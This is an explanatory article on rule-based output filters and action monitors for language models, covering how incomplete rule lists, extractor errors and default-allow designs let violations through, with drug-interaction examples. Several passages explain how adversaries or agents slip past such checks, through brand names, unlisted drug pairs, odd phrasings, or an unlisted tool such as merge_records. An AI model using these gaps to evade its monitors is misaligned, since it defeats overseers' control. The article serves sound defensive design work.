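# Rule-based filters on language model outputs when the list of forbidden patterns is incomplete

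## How a rule-based output filter works and where it can fail

A rule-based output filter is a program that compares a language model's output with a written list of forbidden content, and either passes or blocks it before anyone receives it. Organisations use such filters where explicit rules already govern the work. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rule engines, gives regulations, protocols and authority limits as typical cases. The same kind of check can run on an action that a software agent proposes, such as a refund, and is then called a tool-call gate.

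Security researchers class these filters as "guardrails", along with checks on the user's prompt and on the model's internal state. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) survey guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Their paper, *SoK*, treats every guardrail as a function that returns either "allow" or "block". If the function returns "block", the user gets a stock apology instead of the model's text.

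An entry on the list can be as crude as a banned word. More useful entries are forbidden relations, which are named links between two or more things that an output must not assert or bring about. For example, a rule might forbid recommending two particular drugs together, even though each may be harmless on its own. The intended policy is everything the filter's owner wants to keep out, and the rule list is the part that has been written down. The policy usually covers more than the list, and how well the filter works depends a good deal on that gap.

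### From text to verdict

Take a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. Its rule list has three entries. The chatbot must not recommend sildenafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, together with nitroglycerin, a drug for chest pain, because the two together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. It must not recommend isotretinoin, an acne drug, to someone who is pregnant, or loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, to someone with a fever. (The last two pairs come from a short table of contraindications that Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, built into a system for answering clinicians' questions.)

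Suppose the model writes, "You can take sildenafil tonight and keep using your GTN spray." A component called the extractor turns this sentence into a relation that a program can look up, here `recommend_together(sildenafil, GTN)`. The extractor may be a set of patterns, a trained classifier or a second language model. It also normalises names, so that "GTN", "glyceryl trinitrate" and "nitroglycerin" become one entry. The filter then compares R(y), the set of relations extracted from an output y, with the rule list L, and flags the output if the two share at least one member.

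To apply the isotretinoin rule, the extractor has to read both the patient's question and the answer, because the answer names the drug but the pregnancy is probably mentioned only in the question.

*CORE-Acu* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts acupuncture prescriptions and checks them against more than 1,200 prohibitions, which experts wrote into a knowledge graph (a database of named links). Some prohibitions cover pairs of acupuncture points, and others cover a point and a patient's condition, such as the point LI4 in pregnancy. The program extracts the patient's conditions from the query and the points from the model's draft, then looks up the combinations. If it finds a match, it returns the draft to the model with the offending entry attached, and the model tries again. After five failed drafts, the program withholds the text and asks for human confirmation.

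Besides passing or blocking an answer, a filter can have the model regenerate it or send the case to a person. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system can also insert a safety warning into the text where a refusal would be too strong. Regeneration seems to work better when the model is told exactly what was wrong. Handschuh and colleagues gave a model ten of its own faulty drafts to repair, and it fixed five at the first request when the error message was terse and all ten when the message specified the fix. Those were syntax errors in rule code, though, which are easier to fix than bad medical advice.

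The pipeline must also handle extractor failures. If the extractor returns nothing, the filter has nothing to compare, so under default allow (passing whatever no rule forbids) it passes the output. Handschuh and colleagues mention a hackathon entry that recorded an unreadable reply from its checking model as "clean".

### Three ways to write the same rule

The crudest form is a regular expression, a search pattern for text:

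```
(?is)\bsildenafil\b.*\bnitroglycerin\b|\bnitroglycerin\b.*\bsildenafil\b
```

The opening flags make the search ignore case and continue across line breaks. The `.*` allows any text between the two names, and the vertical bar adds the reverse order. Each `\b` marks the edge of a word. Without it, a short pattern also matches inside longer words. For this reason, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) uses word boundaries to keep "cat" from matching "concatenate" in experiments that remove animal names from article summaries. A regular expression needs no separate extractor, but it tests only whether both names occur, not whether the output recommends anything.

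The same rule as a relation with two arguments looks like this:

```
forbidden: recommend_together(sildenafil, nitroglycerin)
```

*HEM-Med* (2026), a system for recommending medication, stores drug interactions as relations in a graph, where each node is a medicine and each edge connects a pair that may interact. Every edge has a severity score, which an owner could use to block some pairs and only flag others. The stored relations don't depend on wording, so the filter relies entirely on the extractor to recognize an interaction however the output phrases it.

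A logic rule replaces the two names with variables and puts conditions on their types:

```
block :- recommend_together(X, Y), pde5_inhibitor(X), nitrate(Y).
```

A rule can block any output that recommends taking a PDE5 inhibitor (the class of drugs that includes sildenafil) with a nitrate (the class that includes nitroglycerin). This single rule covers every pairing across the two classes, including pairings that nobody thought of when writing it. But it still depends on a list that assigns each drug to its class. If the list doesn't identify a new drug as a PDE5 inhibitor, the filter will let through recommendations to take that drug with a nitrate.

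*An LLM + ASP Workflow for Joint Entity-Relation Extraction* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that uses type conditions, written in answer set programming, a logic-programming language. Each condition restricts what a relation may link. For example, "live in" must join a person to a place, and "kill" must join two people. The program discards any extracted relation that breaks its condition. If nobody has written a condition for a relation, the program treats it as well typed and keeps it.

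With a fine-tuned GPT-4o of August 2024 as the extractor, wrong relations fell from 713 to 482 with the checker on a set of scientific abstracts for which Tran and colleagues had written many type conditions. On a set about drug side effects, for which they had written none, wrong relations fell from 112 to 105. One would expect a larger drop where there are more conditions to check, but its size is doubtful because correct relations on the abstracts also rose, from 244 to 339. The checker only deletes relations, so something else must have differed between the two counts.

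### Five outputs from the medicines assistant

Suppose the assistant uses the two-argument form, with an extractor that recognizes only generic drug names and treats any sentence that links two drugs as a recommendation. The table shows how the filter handles five outputs.

| Output | Relation the filter looks up | Verdict | Result under the intended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can take sildenafil tonight and keep using your nitroglycerin spray." | recommend_together(sildenafil, nitroglycerin) | block | correct block |
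| "Paracetamol is fine for the headache that sildenafil gave you." | recommend_together(paracetamol, sildenafil) | pass | correct pass |
| "Viagra is safe alongside your nitroglycerin spray." | recommend_together(Viagra, nitroglycerin) | pass | miss, because of the brand name |
| "You can take tadalafil with your nitroglycerin spray." | recommend_together(tadalafil, nitroglycerin) | pass | miss, because the list lacks the pair |
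| "Never take sildenafil with nitroglycerin." | recommend_together(sildenafil, nitroglycerin) | block | false block |

Viagra is a brand of sildenafil. Tadalafil is a different drug in the same class with the same danger, so the owner would want that advice stopped too, but tadalafil is not on the list.

A pharmacist can show which part of the filter is at fault by correcting the second column by hand. For the Viagra sentence she writes "sildenafil", and the filter blocks it. For the warning she deletes the relation, since a warning recommends nothing, and the filter passes it. Both mistakes were therefore extraction errors. For the tadalafil sentence the extraction was already correct, but the filter still passes the dangerous advice because the list of forbidden patterns is incomplete.

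The remedies are different too. A better extractor would repair the Viagra sentence and the warning and leave the tadalafil sentence exactly where it was. (The distinction blurs for a filter made only of regular expressions. With no extractor to blame, every unlisted brand name is one more missing pattern.)

### How often the reading goes wrong

A filter that lists only generic drug names can miss answers that use a brand name, and how often this happens depends on the drug and on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, searched model answers for the generic and brand names of three medicines. Of 5,974 answers that named the antidepressant sertraline, only 49 used the brand name Zoloft alone. Of 1,718 that named lisdexamfetamine, 343 used only its brand name, Vyvanse. For lisdexamfetamine, the brand name appeared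 alone in 134 of 406 answers, about a third, when the question came from a patient, and in 65 of 832 when it came from a clinician. A developer who tests a filter on clinicians' questions would therefore underestimate how many answers it misses for patients.

Normalising drug names requires another list, which matches brand names to generic ones. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, notes that most of the prescriptions give a medicine's brand but not its active ingredient, so finding the generic name takes outside pharmacological knowledge. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) uses a language model as the source of that knowledge to build its table of brand synonyms. The prompt asks only about medicines for the nervous system, because different drugs can share a brand name. A synonym table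 can therefore have gaps, like the rule list, and can also match a brand name to the wrong drug.

Even with the names settled, the extractor can miss the relation between them. On the side-effects data, Tran and colleagues' system, after fine-tuning, found 579 of the 696 links between a drug and an adverse effect, or 83%, and reported 105 that were not there. With one worked example in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the same model's F1 score for relations, which penalizes both missed and invented relations, was 37 out of 100, compared with 83 for the fine-tuned version before any rule checking. Newer models may well do better, but these results show how much a filter's performance can depend on the extractor, which is separate from the rules.

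In practice, filters also wrongly block text that merely mentions a drug. Cruz and Rey-Blanco at first ran their contraindication check only when the system was writing a document such as a discharge handout. When they extended it to every kind of task, the system's score on a benchmark of clinicians' conversations dropped by 13.8 percentage points, because the model began to refuse educational questions and requests for help countering misinformation. They then narrowed the check again, to prescriptive output only. The trial used 50 cases, so the size of the drop is a rough estimate, but the cause is the same as for the blocked warning in the table.

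Loosening a pattern to catch more wordings also makes it block more harmless text. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of language models playing the word game Taboo in Italian, one method reduced each forbidden phrase to word stems and banned every matching token in advance. The phrase "per la miseria" contains the common Italian words for "for" and "the", and banning it removed 2,171 tokens from the model's vocabulary.

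### Recall, coverage, residual and false blocks

Three of the five outputs violate the intended policy: the plain sildenafil sentence, the Viagra sentence and the tadalafil sentence. Recall is the share of policy-violating outputs that the filter blocks, here one in three. Coverage is the share of policy-violating outputs whose relation is on the rule list, whether or not the extractor recognises it, here two in three. The residual is the set of violations that no rule on the list describes, here the tadalafil sentence. A false block occurs when the filter rejects an output that the intended policy permits, as it did with one of the two permitted outputs. Wang and colleagues measure this kind of harm with a false positive rate, the share of benign queries that a guardrail flags.

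Coverage is the share of violating outputs that match a pattern on the list, so it depends on how often each pattern occurs. If 90 of 100 violating outputs recommend sildenafil with nitroglycerin and 10 recommend tadalafil with it, a list that includes only the sildenafil pair has 90% coverage. Recall is lower if the model sometimes uses a brand name alone and the filter doesn't recognize it. If that happens about one time in five, as it did for Vyvanse, the filter misses 18 of the 90 sildenafil outputs because of their wording and all 10 tadalafil outputs because their pair isn't listed, so recall is 72%. (The numbers are invented except for the Vyvanse rate, and they assume that the extractor makes no other mistakes.) In this example, the owner would gain more from a synonym table than from a longer list. If 50 of the 100 outputs recommended tadalafil, the longer list would help more.

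Published figures can be mistaken for measures of a filter's recall or coverage. Xu and colleagues report that their knowledge graph covers about 90% of routine clinical pathways, but that is a share of treatments. The share of dangerous prescriptions that their prohibitions describe could be higher or lower. They also report no safety violations in 1,000 test cases, compared with violations in 8.5% of answers from GPT-4o without a filter. The test counts only violations that the filter's own rules detect, and the filter releases a draft only when those rules detect none, so a correctly working program could only score zero. The result confirms that the loop runs as designed but does not measure recall against the intended policy.

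### Learned guards, and why people still write rules

A learned guard is a trained classifier or language model that judges an output without an explicit rule list. Wang and colleagues divide guardrails into those based on rules, those built on statistical models and those that use another language model. Learned guards are the last two groups. If it learned enough pharmacology in training, a learned guard could well block the tadalafil sentence and let the warning through, but nobody can look up beforehand which combinations it will catch.

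The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) argues that general content-safety criteria are not enough for medical risks, which often depend on specialised knowledge and the particular patient. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tests whether guards judge a prescription correctly for a given patient, across 5,001 scenarios and 87 common medicines. Removing the patient's profile hardly changed accuracy, so models with medical training evidently knew about the drugs but made little use of the patient's details. Such a guard would be a poor substitute for even a short rule about isotretinoin and pregnancy.

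Rule-based filters remain appealing for practical reasons. They always give the same verdict when they check the same relations against the same list. When Xu and colleagues' filter rejects a prescription, it identifies the entry responsible, and an expert who disagrees can change that entry. The check is also fast. Tran and colleagues' program took about 10 milliseconds to check all the predictions for a dataset, which the language model had taken around 15 minutes to produce.

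The comparison step has these advantages, but an extractor built on a language model does not. Tran and colleagues ran each of their models three times because the answers varied. Handschuh and colleagues store every model answer and replay it, which makes old verdicts reproducible but does not help with sentences the system has not seen. Using a language model alone can also be cheaper. In one easy review of five documents, they found that the model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost 0.28 cents a case, while combining it with rules cost 0.72 cents a case.

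Handschuh and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier work on machine-learning design that a rule-based safeguard covers only the failures its designers foresaw. Where unforeseen failures matter, they advise adding a model that proposes further possibilities or reviews the rules.

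## What theory says a partial list can guarantee

A filter blocks a violating output only if the output's relation is on the rule list and the extractor recovers that relation from the text. Recall is therefore a product of two rates. Write V for the event that an output violates the intended policy, L for the event that its relation is on the list, and E for the event that the extractor recovers it. With the vertical bar meaning "given",

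```
recall = P(L and E | V)
       = P(L | V) × P(E | L, V)
       = coverage × extraction success
```

The formula holds exactly if extraction success means the success rate on listed violations. It ignores cases where the filter blocks an unlisted violation only because the extractor misreads it as a listed one. A developer more often has a success rate from a general test set. Using that rate assumes that L and E are independent among violations, so that the extractor does equally well on listed and unlisted relations.

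The assumption can easily fail. Suppose the extractor recovers 95% of listed relations, which tend to involve well-known drugs, but only 70% of unlisted ones. If the list covers 80% of relations, the extractor's average success rate is 90%. The formula then gives a recall of 72%, but the true recall is 76%. The formula can also overestimate recall, for example if users who know the list describe listed relations in odd wording to get them past the filter.

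### A thousand outputs

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs violate the policy, coverage is 0.8 and extraction success is 0.9. Recall is then 0.72, so the filter blocks 72 violations and releases 28. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the 900 permitted outputs, it releases 891 of them, and violations make up 3.0% of the 919 released outputs. The table repeats the calculation with a complete list, with perfect extraction and with both.

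| Coverage | Extraction success | Violations blocked | Violations released | All outputs released | Violations among released outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 72 | 28 | 919 | 3.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 901 | 1.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 80 | 20 | 911 | 2.2% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 891 | 0% |

Completing the list helps more than perfecting the extractor here, because coverage was the lower of the two rates. Recall cannot exceed either rate, so if a list covers 80% of violations, a better extractor cannot raise recall above 80%. The table slightly overstates the benefit of a complete list, because it keeps false blocks at 1% even though a longer list gives the filter more chances to match something harmless.

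The last column also needs a baseline. Before filtering, 90% of these outputs were already clean, so a filter that leaves 97% of released outputs clean raises that share by only 7 percentage points.

### Why counting rules misleads

The number of rules on a list is a poor measure of its coverage, because coverage depends on how often each forbidden relation occurs. Suppose there are 100 forbidden relations, and each occurs in proportion to 1 divided by its rank, so the second most common occurs half as often as the most common. The relative frequencies 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100 add up to about 5.19. The 20 most common relations contribute about 3.60 of that, or 69%, while the 20 rarest contribute about 0.22, or 4%.

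Two lists of 20 rules can therefore differ in coverage by a factor of 16. The most common relation alone accounts for 19% of violations, several times as much as the 20 rarest together. The benefit of each added rule also falls quickly as the list grows, and the owner needs rules for the 60 most common relations to cover 90% of violations.

The 1/rank pattern is an illustration, and real violations may be more or less concentrated. It also describes ordinary use, so an owner who cares most about severe harm, or about people looking for gaps in the list, might still want to include the rare relations.

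### What a filter leaves unchanged

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, prove a short lemma about violations that no rule describes. In their setting, a trained model proposes granting or denying each request, such as a request to read an invoice, and a small rule program can overrule it. H is the set of requests that the rules refuse, and the residual surface is the set of unsafe requests outside H.

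The lemma assumes that the rule program runs correctly on every request and places a request in H exactly when the request belongs there. Under these assumptions, the system never grants a request in H. On the residual surface, the rate of unsafe grants is the same with the rule program as without it.

To prove this, let *a* be the action that the model proposes for a request *x*. The program refuses if it places *x* in H, and otherwise returns *a* unchanged. If it reads requests accurately, it refuses every *x* in H, whatever the model proposed, and returns *a* for every *x* on the residual surface, so the share of grants on that surface cannot change.

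Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati don't present this as a new security theorem, since it only confirms that the program does what its definition requires. But it is easy to forget, and it applies directly to text. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, with coverage of 0.8, perfect extraction and no false blocks, rules apply to 80 outputs, and the filter blocks them. No rule applies to the other 920, of which 20 violate the policy, so the violation rate among them is 2.2% both before and after filtering. The overall rate falls from 10% to 2.2% only because the filter removes the 80 listed violations.

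Formally verifying all of the filter's code would not stop any of those 20 outputs. Only new rules would stop them, but new rules may forbid too much. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found that clauses drawn from a policy's prose often forbid things the policy allows.

They also consider the case where the program sometimes misreads requests. The share of requests in H that the system grants is at most the share that the program wrongly places outside H. It can be lower, because the model may refuse some of those requests anyway. This corresponds to the extraction factor in the recall formula. If the extractor misses 10% of listed relations, at most 10% of listed violations get through. Wrongly placing requests in H causes only wrongful refusals. The two error rates should therefore be reported separately, since a combined rate is of little use for estimating how many unsafe requests the system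 will grant.

### What regeneration does to the residual

Many systems ask the model for another answer when the filter rejects one. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are permitted, 8% are listed violations and 2% are unlisted ones, and the system keeps drawing until an answer passes. The first draft is an unlisted violation 2% of the time. In 8% of cases the filter rejects the draft, and the next one again has a 2% chance of being an unlisted violation, and so on:

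```
0.02 + 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.08² × 0.02 + ...  =  0.02 / (1 − 0.08)  ≈  0.022
```

Among 1,000 users, plain blocking would give 20 people an unlisted violation and 80 a refusal, whereas regeneration would give about 22 people an unlisted violation and nobody a refusal. Regeneration may well be worthwhile, because it raises the share of users who get a permitted answer from 90% to 97.8%. The increase in unlisted violations is larger when the model produces violations more often. If a hostile prompt produces 50% listed and 10% unlisted violations, regeneration doubles the unlisted share to 20%.

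The calculation treats each draft as a fresh draw from the same distribution, so it doesn't fit a system that returns the offending rule to the model along with the rejected draft, as Xu and colleagues' acupuncture checker does. The model might use the feedback to write a safe answer, or it might replace sildenafil with the unlisted tadalafil, and arithmetic alone can't show which will happen. In the worst case every rejected draft ends up as an unlisted violation, which raises the share of unlisted violations in the first example to 10%.

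### A finite list is computable

The remaining violations might be due to a fundamental limit of computation. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out where such a limit applies in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They define a policy as a set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that takes a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks or passes the output. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given string is forbidden.

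They prove in Theorem 1 that a model that can produce every finite string has an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable.

For one half of the proof, an algorithm that decides the policy can itself serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose that an exact guard exists. To find out whether a string *w* is forbidden, we can search through prompts and random seeds until some combination makes the model output *w*. The search must end because the model can produce every string. We then give the guard that prompt and *w*, and its verdict tells us whether *w* is forbidden, so the policy is decidable.

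If a policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. If a guard made only finitely many errors, a programmer could in principle correct them all with a table, and the guard would then always be right, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Several policies that sound reasonable are undecidable, such as forbidding every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one, or forbidding any program that would ever perform a harmful action. The second policy is undecidable because a program could silently run some other computation and do harm only if that computation finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a program is harmful could also tell whether an arbitrary computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm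 can do this (the halting problem).

Checking a text for banned phrases is decidable, and a simple machine can do it in one step per character. Checking for forbidden relations is also decidable if the extractor always finishes, because the filter then only has to look up a finite set of relations in a finite list. The filter then exactly enforces one policy, which forbids any text from which this extractor produces a relation on the list.

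The tadalafil sentence in the previous section is a problem because the owner intended a different policy, which a computer could in principle enforce. A catalogue of 2,000 drugs contains 1,999,000 possible pairs, and a computer could easily look up any of them if pharmacologists had established which are dangerous and somebody had entered the results.

Amer and colleagues take the policy as given and treat how to specify it as a separate question. An intended policy that exists partly in its owner's head isn't yet a set of strings, so the theorem doesn't apply to it until somebody makes it precise.

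The theorem also assumes a model with no limit on the length of its outputs. A chatbot that stops at a fixed length can produce only finitely many strings, so an exact guard exists for any well-defined policy. But the existence proof gives no method for finding that guard, and for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can construct the guards for every length limit.

### Stopping actions as they happen

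A guard judges a text before anyone uses it. A monitor instead checks a program's actions one at a time and can stop the program before its next action. For a monitor, a policy is a set of forbidden action sequences, and a forbidden sequence stays forbidden however it continues. Amer and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that an exact monitor, which prevents every forbidden sequence and never interrupts a permitted one, exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given finite sequence is forbidden.

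This condition is easy to meet if the policy names the harmful actions. For example, if an agent must never call `delete_customer_record`, a monitor can enforce that rule exactly by comparing each proposed call with that name and stopping the agent when they match. Inspecting programs before they run can't give the same guarantee for every program, because of the halting problem. The monitor avoids that problem by checking each call just before it runs.

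This is a theoretical advantage of tool-call gates over filters on text. It depends on the monitor observing every action and being able to stop each one, and on the harm lying in the action itself. If an agent uses an ordinary file-writing tool to save a dangerous script, the harm is in the content, so the monitor has to judge text and has the same difficulties as a guard. The later action of running the script may be easier to catch if a monitor covers that too.

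Like any other rule list, a monitor's short list of forbidden actions doesn't cover actions that nobody listed. If the agent can also remove customers through `merge_records`, and that tool isn't on the list, the monitor will enforce the written policy exactly and still let the agent remove customers this way.

### No average error rate follows

Amer and colleagues stress that Theorem 1 counts the strings a guard gets wrong and puts no lower bound on its average error. A guard could be wrong about infinitely many outputs that almost never occur, so the theorem is not evidence that filters work badly.

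For any probability distribution over outputs and any small positive number δ, some finite set of outputs accounts for more than 1 − δ of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted members of this set and blocks everything else never releases a forbidden output, and the chance that it wrongly blocks a permitted one is less than δ. Such a guard exists even if the policy is undecidable. However, someone would still have to sort the members of the set correctly, and no single algorithm can do that for every finite set under an undecidable policy.

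Average error is also a poor guide when users are deliberately trying to get forbidden outputs. Suppose an adversary makes a fraction α of all requests and gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each such output causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per request is then at least α × σ × λ, no matter how small the average error is in ordinary use. With a partial list, σ could be close to 1 for anyone who knows one unlisted relation and can persuade the model to state it. If one request in 1,000 comes from such a person, about one output in 1,000 is a successful attack, even if the list covers 99% of ordinary violations.

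Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule about meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. A demand that a system never output something can't meet that standard.

### An unlisted relation is unknown

When no rule matches an output, the filter's owner can interpret the result in two ways. If they assume the list is complete, which is a closed-world reading, then an unlisted drug pair is safe. If they accept that the list may be missing something, which is an open-world reading, then the pair may or may not be safe.

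Kitzelmann (2026), in *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA*, builds an answer checker on the open-world reading. The checker uses Hetionet, a database of biomedical links, to test proposed answers to questions such as which compounds treat a disease without causing a certain side effect. Kitzelmann assumes that every recorded link is true but some true links are missing, so the checker marks each condition in the question as satisfied, violated or unknown.

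| State of the database | Condition: the compound treats D | Condition: the compound does not cause S |
|---|---|---|
| Link present | satisfied | violated |
| Link absent | unknown | unknown |

The right-hand column matters most for a rule list. An exclusion can be violated or unknown, but the checker never marks it as satisfied, because a missing link doesn't prove that the compound is harmless. Similarly, the absence of a filter rule against tadalafil with nitroglycerin gives no information about whether the pair is safe.

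The checker rejects an answer only if its database shows that the answer violates a condition, so it keeps answers whose status is unknown. Kitzelmann tested the effect of missing links by deleting a random 10% of the relevant ones. On questions with an excluded side effect, 17% of the proposed answers were correct before filtering. Filtering raised this to 62% with the full database and 53% with the thinned one. The gaps let more wrong answers through, but the checker still kept every correct answer, as it must if all recorded links are true. The size of the effect is less certain, because Kitzelmann generated the wrong answers artificially and real gaps are unlikely to be random.

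Engineers who check running programs use similar verdicts for a different reason. In *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), a monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation of a run satisfies the rule, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. If the rule is that an agent must never email customer data outside the company, the verdict after ten harmless actions is still "?", because the eleventh could be the forbidden email. Once the agent sends that email, the verdict is permanently "false". The monitor cannot return "true" as long as the agent can send email.

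*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, extends this to monitors that observe only part of what happens, so "?" can also mean that the monitor hasn't observed enough to decide. A longer rule list would not remove either kind of uncertainty, since one comes from not knowing what will happen next and the other from not seeing everything that has happened.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that labels household robots' plans "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It approves safe plans and sends unsafe ones back to the language model with an explanation. If the verdict is unknown, it asks the user for the missing information, adds the answer to its database and checks again. After a fixed number of rounds without a safe plan, it rejects the task. Asking the user makes sense when they can see the missing fact, such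 as whether a pot is metal, but a patient asking about two medicines can't be expected to know how the drugs interact.

The owner could also send unknown cases to a learned guard, but only if the rules can abstain. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati point out that the access-control rules that programs usually learn from past decisions never abstain. The most common kind of rule set refuses any request that no rule permits, so a learned guard would have nothing to decide.

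### Default allow and default deny

Most rule-based output filters use default allow, so they pass any output that the list of forbidden patterns doesn't cover. A default-deny filter lists permitted outputs and blocks everything else.

Security engineers have favoured default deny since the 1970s, when they called the principle "fail-safe defaults". They reasoned that a legitimate user who is refused because a list of permissions is incomplete will complain, while a gap in a list of prohibitions may go unnoticed because the system carries on as normal.

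MITRE's *CWE-184*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers this kind of failure under the title "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". One of its examples is an interface for language-model text generation that blocked dangerous file paths but left the Windows backslash off its list, which let attackers delete arbitrary files. Another is a web application that filtered "http" and "https" addresses but not "ftp". MITRE advises developers not to rely on such lists alone, and suggests using them to detect suspicious activity, alongside lists of acceptable inputs. The entry concerns software inputs, where attackers can encode the same character in many ways, but a similar problem arises with outputs because a language model can phrase the same advice in many ways.

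Default deny blocks permitted outputs that its list omits, and the example of 1,000 outputs gives an idea of how many. Suppose extraction is perfect and the owner's list is 80% complete, whether it describes violations or permitted outputs. Under default allow, the list describes 80 of the 100 violations, and the filter releases the other 20. Under default deny, the list describes 720 of the 900 permitted outputs, and the filter blocks the other 180. It releases no violations, provided every permission is correct. On these numbers, default deny is worth choosing only if releasing one violation is worse than blocking nine permitted outputs.

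The choice is harder for ordinary prose because most harmless sentences contain no drug relation. A filter that required a permitted relation would block "Good morning". The filter therefore has to allow text with no relation, so the extractor must distinguish such text from text in which it failed to detect one. If it can't, the violations it misses will pass under default deny as well.

Default deny is more practical for tool calls, because an agent has a fixed set of tools, but its protection still depends largely on how narrow the permissions are. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, notes that a list of allowed tools stops an attack only if the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't. For example, an agent that may send email can also send it to an attacker. In one case, *Sapien*'s engine let the agent email only the person who had written the original message.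 Permissions on arguments can also be too loose. If an agent needs to write to one file but may write to the whole code repository, an attacker can use it to change the other files.

Permissions can also be too tight. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that blocks an agent's actions by default if the policy checker fails. Field testing showed that policies could be so narrow that developers switched off the protection altogether, which reduced its recall to zero.

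Amer and colleagues add that blocking too much is not necessarily safer than blocking too little, because a blocked output may contain a warning that somebody needs. In the previous section, for example, the medicines assistant's filter blocked "Never take sildenafil with nitroglycerin". Their theorem doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to count false blocks as possible harms rather than just inconveniences.

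### Covering pairs that nobody listed

The class rule from the previous section, which blocks any PDE5 inhibitor recommended with any nitrate, can replace many listed pairs. For four PDE5 inhibitors (sildenafil, tadalafil, vardenafil and avanafil) and three nitrates for chest pain (nitroglycerin, isosorbide dinitrate and isosorbide mononitrate), a list of pairs needs 12 entries. Covering them by class takes one rule and seven facts that assign each drug to its class. When a fifth PDE5 inhibitor comes on the market, the owner adds one fact instead of three pairs.

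On the three-valued reading, tadalafil with nitroglycerin moves from unknown to violated, because the verdict now follows from the class rule.

The same device works for an agent's actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives this rule in Datalog, a logic language:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule blocks an action *a* that sends data outside the organisation if the action is also tainted (influenced by an untrusted source) and carries a secret. The rule doesn't name a tool, so it applies to emails, web uploads and chat messages alike. Further rules can determine which actions count as external sends. Wu and colleagues' household checker also uses properties. It flags a metal pot in a running microwave because the pot is metal, so it would flag a metal fork too.

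If the class table leaves out tadalafil, the filter misses all three pairs that include it. The filter catches a violating output only when the table contains both drugs. If the table contains the PDE5 inhibitor in 95% of violating outputs and the nitrate in 95%, and the gaps are independent, coverage is about 90%.

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which checks agents' tool use with logic rules, also presents its rules as an executable specification without proof that they are complete. A missing fact about a tool can still lead to a wrong decision. The paper recommends testing the rules on scenarios written by people who didn't write them, because someone who forgot a case when writing the rules will probably forget it again when writing the tests.

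Classes can also be too wide. Miconazole nitrate is an antifungal cream, and "nitrate" in its name refers only to the salt form of the drug. If someone fills the class table by searching for drug names that contain "nitrate", the filter will block advice to use the cream while taking sildenafil, a combination the rule wasn't meant to prevent.

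## Experiments that vary the rules or the wording

If coverage limits recall, a checker with more rules should catch more errors, and the gain should depend on how many errors the new rules reach. *NeSySpec* (Basciano, Antenori and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this with a neuro-symbolic auditor, a system that combines written rules with learned parameters. The auditor checks aircraft specifications, such as weight, wingspan and range, for entries that somebody has altered. It is not a text filter, and no language model writes the records it checks.

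The rules are 12 physical constraints, most of which link several fields of a record. For example, an aircraft's aspect ratio must equal its wingspan squared divided by its wing area. One narrow-body jet in the test set has a wingspan of 34.1 metres, a wing area of 122.6 square metres and a stated aspect ratio of 9.48, which agrees with the formula. Other constraints set a range of plausible values, which the system learns from 44 training aircraft. In the same jet's record, a program had cut the thrust from 192 to 160 kilonewtons. This lowered the thrust-to-weight ratio to 0.24, below the learned minimum of 0.278, so the auditor flagged the record.

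Basciano and colleagues retrained the auditor with different subsets of the constraints and measured how well each version told altered records from unaltered ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered record gets a worse score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over three groups of aircraft held out of training, AUROC was 0.535 with one constraint and 0.723 with all twelve. Each added constraint helped less than the one before. But detection rose roughly linearly with the share of edits that changed a field some constraint uses, and a straight line accounted for 88% of the variation (R²).

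Simple arithmetic would lead one to expect a straight line. Let *c* be the share of altered records that some constraint reaches, and *a* the AUROC on those records. An alteration that no constraint reaches leaves the score unchanged, so the AUROC on the rest should be about 0.5:

```
AUROC = c × a + (1 − c) × 0.5
      = 0.5 + c × (a − 0.5)
```

The line is straight if *a* stays about the same as constraints are added. AUROC measures ranking, so 0.723 doesn't mean that the auditor catches 72% of altered records.

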